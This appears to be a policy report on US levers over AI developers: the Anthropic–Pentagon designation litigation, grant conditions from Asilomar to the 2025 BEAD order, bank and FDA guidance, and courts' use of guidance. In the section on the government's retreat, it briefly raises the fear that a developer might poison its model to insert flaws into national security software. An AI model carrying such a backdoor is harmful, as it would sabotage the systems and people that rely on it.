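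On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

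### What the military can reasonably demand

The military has good reason to object to limits like Anthropic's. Officers plan operations around their tools and need to know in advance what those tools will do. The term "lethal autonomous warfare" is imprecise, and an officer might reasonably wonder whether it covers a system that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even an offer to grant exceptions by telephone would worry a commander.

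The government also argues on democratic grounds that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while Amodei is unelected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after the April order that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

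Anthropic replies that it never claimed authority over military decisions, and that it offered a product on stated terms, which a buyer can refuse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The developer may also know better than the buyer where its model fails. If a manufacturer warns that a helicopter is unsafe above a certain altitude, an air force would be unwise to treat the warning as a challenge to its authority.

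The military's argument justifies refusing to buy Claude, and Anthropic doesn't dispute the Pentagon's right to do that. It is a much weaker reason to call the company a security risk. The government's best reply is that cancelling its own contracts would leave Claude inside products that other contractors supply. That concern is real, but Michael did not raise it in his memorandum. As Lin pointed out, the ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontractors, and they would have given Anthropic a chance to respond first. The Pentagon could also have told contractors which models it would accept in each product.

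The government retreated from the broadest version of the ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers also said that, under the section 3252 designation, contractors could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. This is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would poison its models, since a poisoned model could put flaws into that software.

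### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI had received an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling in June 2025, and Google and xAI had received theirs in July. News outlets reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Such a limit mostly repeats rules the Pentagon already has to follow. OpenAI argued that its contract went further because it locked in the rules as they then stood and let the company keep running its own safety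 systems. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called these protections "safety theater" in a message to his staff. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

It is harder to show that Hegseth's January memorandum made these companies weaken their policies. OpenAI had already removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. The prospect of defense contracts may have influenced both decisions, but they came before the memorandum. OpenAI's later amendment tightened its limits in response to public pressure.

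Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer whose limits were removed by a buyer. It dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before anyone threatened it with a designation, because the Pentagon made that a condition of a larger deployment. A government buyer can therefore remove a voluntary limit the same way it imposes one, by setting conditions on a purchase, without a court's approval. Anthropic kept the last two limits at considerable risk. It estimated that the full set of penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a loss that few of the Pentagon's smaller suppliers could survive.

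## How do grant conditions carry principles to researchers and states?

Grant conditions, like contract clauses, bind only those who accept the money. The recipients are mostly universities, hospitals and state governments, so the conditions rarely bind AI developers directly. In the 1970s, American funders used grant conditions to make scientists' own safety principles mandatory for grant recipients. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered agencies to use them to discourage states from passing binding AI laws.

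### From the award to repayment

An applicant for a federal grant usually signs certifications, such as one that it obeys civil-rights law. If it wins the grant, the agency sends a notice of award that lists the terms. 2 CFR Part 200, OMB's government-wide rules on how recipients spend and account for federal money, also applies to most grants. A recipient that passes part of a grant to another organisation must also pass on the relevant terms, and a recipient that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year must have an independent audit.

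When a recipient breaks a grant term, the agency can add conditions, withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs or end the grant. It can also recover misspent money and start debarment, and a false certification can lead to a case under the False Claims Act. One laboratory's breach can put a whole university's funding at risk, which gives administrators a strong reason to monitor researchers' compliance.

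Part 200 also lets an agency end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", where the law allows it. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including research on misinformation. Recipients of cancelled grants have struggled to recover the money quickly. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Supreme Court let the government keep similar cancellations in place because a majority thought claims for the money probably belonged in a different court.

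### Four constitutional limits

Congress can use grant conditions to get what it could not require directly, because recipients are free to refuse the money. The Supreme Court has set limits on this power, and four of them matter most here.

| Limit | Case | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice | *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981) | A grant resembles a contract, and a state cannot knowingly accept terms that it cannot find |
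| Relation to the programme | *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) | Congress could tie highway money to a drinking age of 21 because both concerned safe travel |
| No coercion | *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) | A state that could lose over 10% of its budget has no real choice |
| No control of outside speech | *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) | The government can decide what its money pays for, but not what the recipient says elsewhere |

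All four cases concerned conditions that Congress had written into statutes. A president or agency that wants to add its own condition also needs permission from Congress, which controls federal spending.

### How Asilomar became a condition of NIH funding

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Nobody had to comply, but researchers appear to have done so. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk.

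The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this agreement into its Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules in 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, banned some experiments and required each institution to set up a biosafety committee. Compliance was a condition of NIH funding. The guidelines came to cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH money for some of it, including projects NIH did not fund. NIH could stop funding the offending project or the institution's other recombinant DNA work.

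NIH did punish people, including Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 he treated two patients abroad with genetically altered bone marrow cells without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as department head.

A company that took no NIH money had no duty to follow the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private laboratories but passed none. NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily, and many did. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone who did this research in the city.

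NIH's containment rules are the strongest precedent for turning a voluntary AI principle into a grant condition. They set specific containment levels and held the institution responsible, and NIH could impose a serious penalty. They worked mainly because most American scientists in the field needed NIH money. NIH could also relax the rules as evidence showed that the early fears were exaggerated, and changing a statute would have taken longer.

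The rules on human research developed in a similar way. After the Tuskegee study was exposed, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress created a commission on research ethics. Its Belmont Report (1979) set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal regulations turned these principles into requirements for informed consent, fair selection of subjects and approval by a review board, and in 1991 more than a dozen federal agencies adopted the regulations as the Common Rule. In 2001 the government suspended nearly all federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins University for several days after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study.

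Here too, the conditions do not cover privately funded research. In 2012 Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the changes affected their moods. The journal that published the results later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Even where the rule applies, review boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a chatbot study can therefore protect the participants, but it should not weigh the chatbot's possible effects on everyone else.

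### AI terms in science, health and education grants

Funders' AI terms mostly cover how recipients use AI, and few address how to build it safely. Since September 2025, NIH has refused to consider applications "substantially developed by AI". If it discovers the AI use after making an award, it can disallow costs or end the grant. NSF has encouraged applicants to disclose their use of generative AI and barred its reviewers from uploading proposals to unapproved tools.

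In 2025, NIH went further and barred researchers who get access to its restricted human genomic data from sharing generative models trained on that data, because someone might be able to extract the data from the model. This term is specific enough that a researcher could clearly violate it.

A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals and other recipients of federal health money to make "reasonable efforts", starting in May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination caused by software that guides patient care. Recipients that violate the rule can ultimately lose their federal funds, and few hospitals could survive that loss. This makes the rule one of the strongest links between federal money and an AI fairness principle, although a hospital can usually do little about a flawed tool except change how its staff use it or stop buying it.

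The Education Department's terms are weaker. In July 2025 it told schools that they could spend existing grants on AI and listed principles for doing so, such as keeping teachers in charge and protecting privacy. A school that ignores these principles breaks no new rule, though existing privacy and civil-rights laws still apply. The department also proposed to favour grant applicants who teach students about AI, which would improve their chances of winning but create no duty for anyone else.

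Funders outside the federal government have also tried to influence the design of AI research. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but applicants to the EU's Horizon Europe programme have had to explain why the AI they plan to develop or use is technically robust. One AI grant programme at Stanford University released money only after researchers had described their project's risks to society and discussed them with a panel. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who ran the programme, found that 58% of the researchers they surveyed thought it had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, but researchers who want another grant have some reason to give favourable answers.

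### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), uses grant conditions to discourage states from making AI rules, whereas NIH used them to create rules where there were none. President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, arguing that 50 different sets of AI laws would hold American companies back.

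The main source of pressure is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Congress created it in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it, and fixed each state's share by formula. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, let cheaper satellite and wireless services compete for the work. According to *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026), the changes left more than $21 billion unspent.

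The order gave Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and issue a policy notice making states with such laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the leftover money for purposes other than building networks. States had hoped to spend this money on things like mapping, affordable devices and digital-skills training.

A law is onerous if it conflicts with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Commerce's list must include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The first category seems aimed at Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the order criticises by name. The second could include the safety disclosures that California and New York require of frontier developers, depending on how Commerce reads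 the First Amendment.

The order exempts child safety, data centres and states' own purchasing from the administration's proposal for a federal statute, but not from the funding condition. The White House did say that it would not target laws protecting children, but the order itself does not give legislators that assurance.

A second provision could affect far more money. It required every agency to consider whether it could make its discretionary grants conditional on a state having no conflicting AI law. A state that already had such a law could keep the grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

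#### A condition that nobody has written

Commerce missed its deadline of 11 March 2026 and had published neither document by 22 June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the policy notice was still missing in late September, when senators from both parties asked Commerce to say how states could use the money. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that NTIA had by then decided to spend part of the $21 billion on connecting more homes and businesses. Because the AI condition covers only non-deployment funds, the more NTIA spends on networks, the less money states stand to lose under the condition.

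Lawmakers in several states reacted anyway:

- **Louisiana.** Legislators withdrew bipartisan AI bills after hearing that the administration might withhold the money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). The Center Square put the amount at risk at roughly $800 million. Vincent Cox, a Republican whom the governor's office asked to shelve two bills, liked his bill but said that "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026).
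- **Virginia.** Cliff Hayes, who chairs a technology committee, turned his bill on certifying trusted AI providers into a study. He blamed the order in Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). Bills on chatbots and minors, insurance claims and mental-health treatment also stalled, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026).
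- **Missouri.** A Senate debate on an AI bill in April turned quickly to whether it would cost the state its broadband money, as the St. Joseph Post (2026) reported.

Hayes said that $1.48 billion was at stake, while Cardinal News estimated more than $800 million. The larger figure is Virginia's whole original BEAD allocation, but the order doesn't affect most of that money if the state has committed it to building networks. A vague threat can be more effective than a precise one. Because Hayes could not look up which laws were onerous or how much funding his own would cost the state, he had to allow for the worst case.

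Utah is a less certain example. A Republican's bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) does not mention broadband money as a reason, and legislators may instead have been unwilling to defy a president of their own party.

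Politicians' explanations also call for some caution, because a federal threat is a convenient excuse for dropping a bill that was already in trouble. A California legislator blamed new BEAD terms when she shelved a bill on affordable internet, but Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California* points out that industry and digital-inclusion groups had both been objecting to it. The Louisiana evidence is stronger because several legislators gave the same account and the governor's office intervened.

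States generally kept pursuing AI legislation despite the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before and that the White House had given no sign of withholding money. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require independent audits of frontier developers. The threat therefore seems to have stopped some bills, mostly in states where rural broadband mattered a great deal, without changing the national trend.

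#### Would the condition survive in court?

McGrail thinks the AI condition on BEAD grants would probably fail, mainly because the BEAD statute never mentions AI. NTIA can approve a state's spending plan only if the plan is in "the public interest" and serves the statute's purposes. The administration apparently argues that AI increases demand for fast networks, so laws that burden AI undermine BEAD. McGrail replies that those requirements apply to the spending plan, not to the state's other laws. The administration's logic would also let NTIA punish a state for its cryptocurrency rules, since cryptocurrency uses the internet too. He adds that NTIA would be overriding Congress's formula for dividing the money.

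McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and advised the Commerce Department's deputy secretary under President Biden, but he concedes several points to the administration. He thinks the condition is probably not coercive, because even the most exposed states would lose only about 2–3% of a year's spending, far below the level in *NFIB*. He considers the relation between AI and broadband a closer question, which will probably depend on how a court reads the statute.

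The harder problem for states may be getting a court to consider their objections. The BEAD statute sends challenges to one federal court in Washington, which must uphold NTIA's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that the statute doesn't protect decisions that fall outside it. They could also bring constitutional claims, since courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking them.

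Two other facts help the states. In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a similar condition to a budget bill, tying BEAD money to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Courts give limited weight to failed bills, but it is awkward to claim a power six months after the Senate refused to grant it. The second fact is that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that NTIA's June 2025 changes to BEAD were a rule that NTIA should have sent to Congress before it took effect, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025). By the same reasoning, NTIA would have to send Congress an AI policy notice.

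As of early December 2026, no state appears to have sued over the AI condition, and there is little to sue over until Commerce issues the notice. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act under a different part of the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement and the legislature replaced the act before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

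California's dispute over other BEAD terms shows what may happen if Commerce does write the condition. NTIA has imposed terms that bar states from enforcing net neutrality and price rules for internet service. The bar lasts 14 years, according to Dayen (2026) in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. In November California accepted $1.4 billion while disputing those terms, Johnson (2026) reports in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. The objection did not change NTIA's position, according to Neenan (2026) in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. A state that takes the money and keeps enforcing its rules risks having to repay it, so California and NTIA may well end up in court.

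### Few frontier developers need a grant

None of the leading American frontier developers appears to depend on federal grants. Their money comes from investors, customers and, in Google's case, advertising. NSF's budget has been about $9 billion a year, while Google's parent company spent roughly ten times that on data centres and other equipment in 2025. Stanford's AI Index Report 2025 found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. In the 1970s NIH could set rules for genetic engineering because it paid for most of the research, but no public funder pays for most frontier AI research.

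Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have even supported a government research programme, contributing computing, models or credits when NSF launched a pilot in 2024 to give academics access to AI computing. A grant condition could still reach university researchers who test frontier models, and the hospitals and schools that use them. But the threat of losing grants puts little pressure on a developer that takes none. So far, the federal grant condition most relevant to frontier developers has been the threat to withhold funding from states that might regulate them.

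## When does agency guidance bind banks and device makers in practice?

Agency guidance binds a company in practice when the agency that wrote it also approves the company's products or inspects it regularly. Banks must undergo regular examinations, and a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI software that detects strokes. Companies in both industries therefore treat many documents marked "nonbinding" much like rules. Most developers of general-purpose AI models have no such examiner or reviewer.

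### Why companies follow guidance they could ignore

The most detailed evidence comes from *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), for which Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and nonprofits in eight fields of regulation. He found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, though the pressure depends on how Congress designed the regulatory scheme. Interviews like these are good for learning why companies comply, but they can't measure how often companies do so.

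For drugs and medical devices, the pressure builds up in four steps:

1. The company cannot sell the product until the FDA agrees, so a refusal can cost it the whole investment.
2. The law leaves reviewers a lot of discretion over what evidence is good enough. The published guidance is the best available indication of what they will accept, and reviewers work from it when they meet applicants.
3. The company has to design its studies and pay for them before it gets an answer. If it asks to do something different, a former official told Parrillo, the FDA often replies, "you can, but it will be a review issue".
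4. Reviewers can assess a familiar kind of application faster. An unusual one raises questions, and the company loses sales while it answers them.

Another former official described the approach as finding out what the FDA wants, then doing it without arguing. A trade association official said that companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance that is still open for public comment.

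Much of an agency's power comes from its ability to delay a company's business. A carmaker cannot sell a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, so it does what the certifying office asks. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its permit can keep operating under the old one, so it argues with the EPA much more freely.

Banks also need approval for some things, such as mergers, but the main pressure on them comes from repeated inspections. Banking law is so complicated that a bank will probably break some rule eventually, and it wants examiners to treat the mistake as an honest one. A former Federal Reserve official who has counselled banks told Parrillo that a bank should never answer an examiner with "it was only guidance". But another interviewee thought a bank might antagonize its regulator over a line of business worth $100 million, though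 not over one worth $10 million or $20 million.

### When a court will treat guidance as a rule

The D.C. Circuit gave the leading statement of when guidance is binding in practice in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). An EPA regulation required states to add regular pollution monitoring to a factory's permit if the existing standards had none. In 1998 the EPA issued guidance telling states to review existing monitoring too, and to require more if it was inadequate. Power companies and other industries sued. The EPA argued that the court could not review the guidance because it was not binding, citing a closing paragraph that called it "intended solely as guidance".

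The court listed four signs that a document is binding "for all practical purposes":

- The agency acts as if the document controls what its field staff do.
- It treats the document the same way as a legislative rule.
- It bases enforcement actions on the document.
- It leads companies or state officials to believe that it will reject permits that do not comply.

The judges dismissed the closing paragraph as boilerplate and wrote that the rest of the document "reads like a ukase", meaning a decree of the Russian tsar. They held that the EPA had in effect amended its regulation, which it could not do without public comment.

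Although this test would in principle cover a lot of guidance, Parrillo found that courts mostly look for mandatory words, such as "shall" instead of "may", and almost never strike down guidance solely because of how officials use it. An agency can therefore survive a lawsuit by avoiding mandatory words, while companies remain under just as much pressure to comply. Even a company that wins in court will face the same agency the next time it needs an approval. Whether judges should defer to guidance when they interpret the law is a separate question.

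### Banks and model risk

Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told them how to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), also a bank regulator, adopted it in 2017.

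The central idea of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge": informed people with no stake in the answer should look for a model's weaknesses and have enough influence to get them fixed. Banks should keep an inventory of their models, test each one before use, compare its predictions with what happened, and review it at least once a year. The people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who built it or use it. The same standards apply to models a bank buys, so it can't excuse a bad credit model by blaming the vendor.

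Suppose a bank approves credit cards with a machine-learning model that only its own developers have checked. After reading the validation file and interviewing staff, examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank is expected to fix. If the bank doesn't, they can lower its confidential rating, which may prevent it from opening branches or buying another bank. Serious problems that go uncorrected can lead to a public enforcement action, with fines or the removal of executives.

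Banks' trade groups objected that findings like these turned guidance into law. In 2018 the regulators said they do not criticize banks for "violations" of guidance, and the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) made this binding on the Federal Reserve. Examiners may not base a finding or an enforcement action on a failure to follow guidance, but they may still criticize a weak practice before it becomes illegal and cite guidance as an example of a better one. In the credit card case, the examiner would have to write that the bank's checks on its model were inadequate, not that the bank had violated SR 11-7, but the bank would have to do much the same work either way.

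One commenter on the rule doubted that "human beings" could apply this distinction in practice, but the Federal Reserve thought the distinction was clear. The Federal Reserve also refused to promise that banks following the examples in its guidance would be safe from criticism, since an example may not suit every bank.

#### The 2026 revision

The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's looser *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

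| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Validation | Generally by staff who did not build the model and do not use it | Quality depends on the rigor of the review, not on the organization chart |
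| Failure to follow it | Banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | "Will not result in supervisory criticism" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Under a footnote to SR 26-2, regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. KPMG reads this as the only remaining basis for criticism. If examiners read it the same way, they will have less room to act early than the 2021 rule gave them. The OCC also withdrew the model-risk booklet from its examiners' handbook, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

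The regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents from SR 26-2 because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk practices should determine how it controls them. SR 26-2 therefore covers an ordinary machine-learning model that decides whether to grant a loan, but not a generative AI chatbot that explains the decision to the customer. An opinion article in American Banker criticized the exclusion for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems themselves. The regulators plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

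The exclusion probably removed less than it appears to. SR 11-7 defined a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", which fits a credit score much better than a paragraph of text. An examiner who found a bank using an untested language model to refuse loans could still call that unsafe, but would have to make the case without a document that describes adequate testing.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measure of how banks' model validation changed because of SR 11-7, and such a study would be hard to do because examination findings are confidential. Some indirect evidence suggests that banks felt bound. The law firm Davis Polk writes that the 2011 text was widely viewed as overly prescriptive, which suggests that banks did not feel free to ignore it. In SR 26-2, the regulators also describe model inventories as common industry practice, though large banks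 might have kept them without the guidance.

### Medical devices that learn

In October 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for "good machine learning practice" in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should train and test a model on data that represent the patients it is meant for, keep the training and test data separate, and monitor the model once doctors are using it. They should also test how well doctors perform with the model and how well it performs alone. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that developers have generally adopted the principles even though the FDA does not present them as firm requirements.

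The principles are too general to work as a checklist, since "representative" does not specify how many patients to include or from which hospitals. The FDA's guidance on device changes is much more specific. A company normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for developers who want to retrain a model every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. In December 2024 the FDA completed guidance that recommends that a company describe each planned change, explain how it will test the change and when it will reject it, and assess the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another review.

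Here the company follows guidance both to get a benefit and to avoid a refusal. Unlike the guidance, the approved plan has legal force, because a significant change outside the plan requires a new review. Companies reported such a plan for 16.7% of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Most companies with devices authorized that year had applied before the guidance was final, so the share may have grown since.

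#### Did the 2021 principles make devices more transparent?

In a 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* study, researchers scored the public summaries of 1,012 FDA-reviewed AI devices on 17 items, such as the data behind the model and its measured accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Devices reviewed after the 2021 principles scored 0.88 points higher than earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than one extra item per device. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the principles. Medical journals and hospitals were asking for more information about AI in the same years, so the principles may explain only part of the increase.

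Reporting on patients' race or ethnicity shows a similar pattern. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* found this information for 15.5% of the devices authorized in 2024. An earlier review of 692 devices, cited in *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, found it for 3.6%. The two reviews may have counted differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Low scores don't prove that companies ignored the principles. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* points out that companies may give the FDA detailed information about development and testing, only some of which reaches the public, partly because of confidentiality rules. A company could have tested its model carefully on women and men and reported this only to the FDA. If approval doesn't depend on a fuller public summary, the company has little reason to write one.

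Clinical trials are similarly rare. HealthDay reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are similar enough to an existing product, a route that often requires no such trial. Device makers appear to do little more than reviewers require.

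### Does this avoid public rulemaking?

Critics object that agencies use guidance to make law without the public process that Congress required. The judges in *Appalachian Power* described how agencies can expand a few words in a regulation into hundreds of pages of guidance, until "law is made, without notice and comment". *Backdoor rulemaking*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites a count of more than 73,000 federal guidance documents by September 2020 and argues that companies often treat them as binding whatever their legal status. A small company may not know which of them apply to it.

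Regulated companies often want the guidance, though. The head of one law firm's FDA practice told Parrillo that her clients complained far more often about reviewers who departed from guidance than about reviewers who followed it too closely. A company about to spend $100 million on a study wants to know what the FDA will accept, and it doesn't want a competitor to get an easier deal. Parrillo also found little sign that officials use guidance in bad faith to coerce companies. Most of the pressure to follow guidance comes from the approval and inspection systems that Congress created, so it would continue even if every official acted in good faith.

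That is a good reason to issue guidance, but a weaker reason to skip public comment. Companies that value predictability can also get it from a legislative rule, which is harder to withdraw. Patients and bank customers have an interest in what the guidance requires too, but they are rarely present when a company discusses its application with a reviewer. An agency can relax its guidance as quickly as it tightened it, and these groups lose out if it does. Because few patients and customers can take part in individual cases, Parrillo suggests that agencies ask for their views when first writing the guidance. The FDA already invites comments on much of its important guidance.

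### Why general-purpose developers mostly escape

A developer can release a general-purpose language model in the United States without any agency's approval, and no examiner visits the developer each year. Government assessment under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so if the assessors recommend another month of testing, the developer can still release the model on schedule. The developer may want to stay on good terms with the government, especially if the government is a customer, but no official can pressure it by delaying a release, as the FDA can with a device maker.

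Parrillo found that guidance had less influence where an agency could only bring occasional cases after the fact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, examines large banks but not many of the smaller nonbank lenders it oversees, and some of those lenders do not invest in compliance at all. Most AI developers are in a similar position with the agencies that enforce consumer protection law.

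A developer that sells a model for diagnosing disease can come under FDA review. It can usually avoid review by marketing the model for general use, even if many people ask the model about their symptoms. The FDA also chooses not to require review of some low-risk health software, such as apps that log weight or remind people to take medication (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

Banks and device makers can respond to agency guidance by asking more of the developers whose models they use. A device maker that builds on a general-purpose model has to show the FDA that the finished product works, so it may ask the developer for test results or advance notice of updates. Banks have had less reason to ask since April 2026. SR 26-2 tells them to understand and validate the models they buy, even when a vendor keeps the code and data secret, but it doesn't cover the generative models they buy from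 frontier developers.

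## When do courts rely on nonbinding guidance?

Judges can give weight to nonbinding guidance when deciding what a statute means or what a company should have known. The Supreme Court did this in the 1970s, when it used federal guidelines to judge employers' hiring tests. In three prominent later cases about data security and algorithms, judges relied mainly on statutes and earlier decisions, and the guidance had little effect.

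### Four uses of guidance

| Use | What the court is deciding | Weight of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | What a statute means | As much as the agency's reasoning deserves |
| An agency's reading of its own rule | What an ambiguous regulation means | Often decisive, if the reading passes several tests |
| Notice | Whether the defendant could have known that its conduct might be illegal | One piece of evidence |
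| Background | Some other question | Little or none |

The leading case on how nonbinding guidance can persuade courts is *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), in which workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on call in case of fire. The official in charge of the federal wage law had published a bulletin on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that his views did not bind judges but were "a body of experience and informed judgment" that judges could use. Legal Planet's *After Loper, It's Skidmore All the Way* (2024) quotes the factors that determine how much weight such views get, including how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent.

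Courts defer more when an agency interprets its own regulation, but *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) narrowed this deference. A judge must first try to interpret the regulation without the agency's help. If it is still ambiguous, the judge defers only to a reasonable reading that is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgment. For example, if the health department published guidance on what "reasonable efforts" means in its rule on discriminatory clinical software, a court might defer to it.

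NIST's AI Risk Management Framework fits neither use well, because NIST doesn't administer a statute or regulation that governs AI developers. A lawyer could still cite the framework as notice, background or evidence of negligence.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

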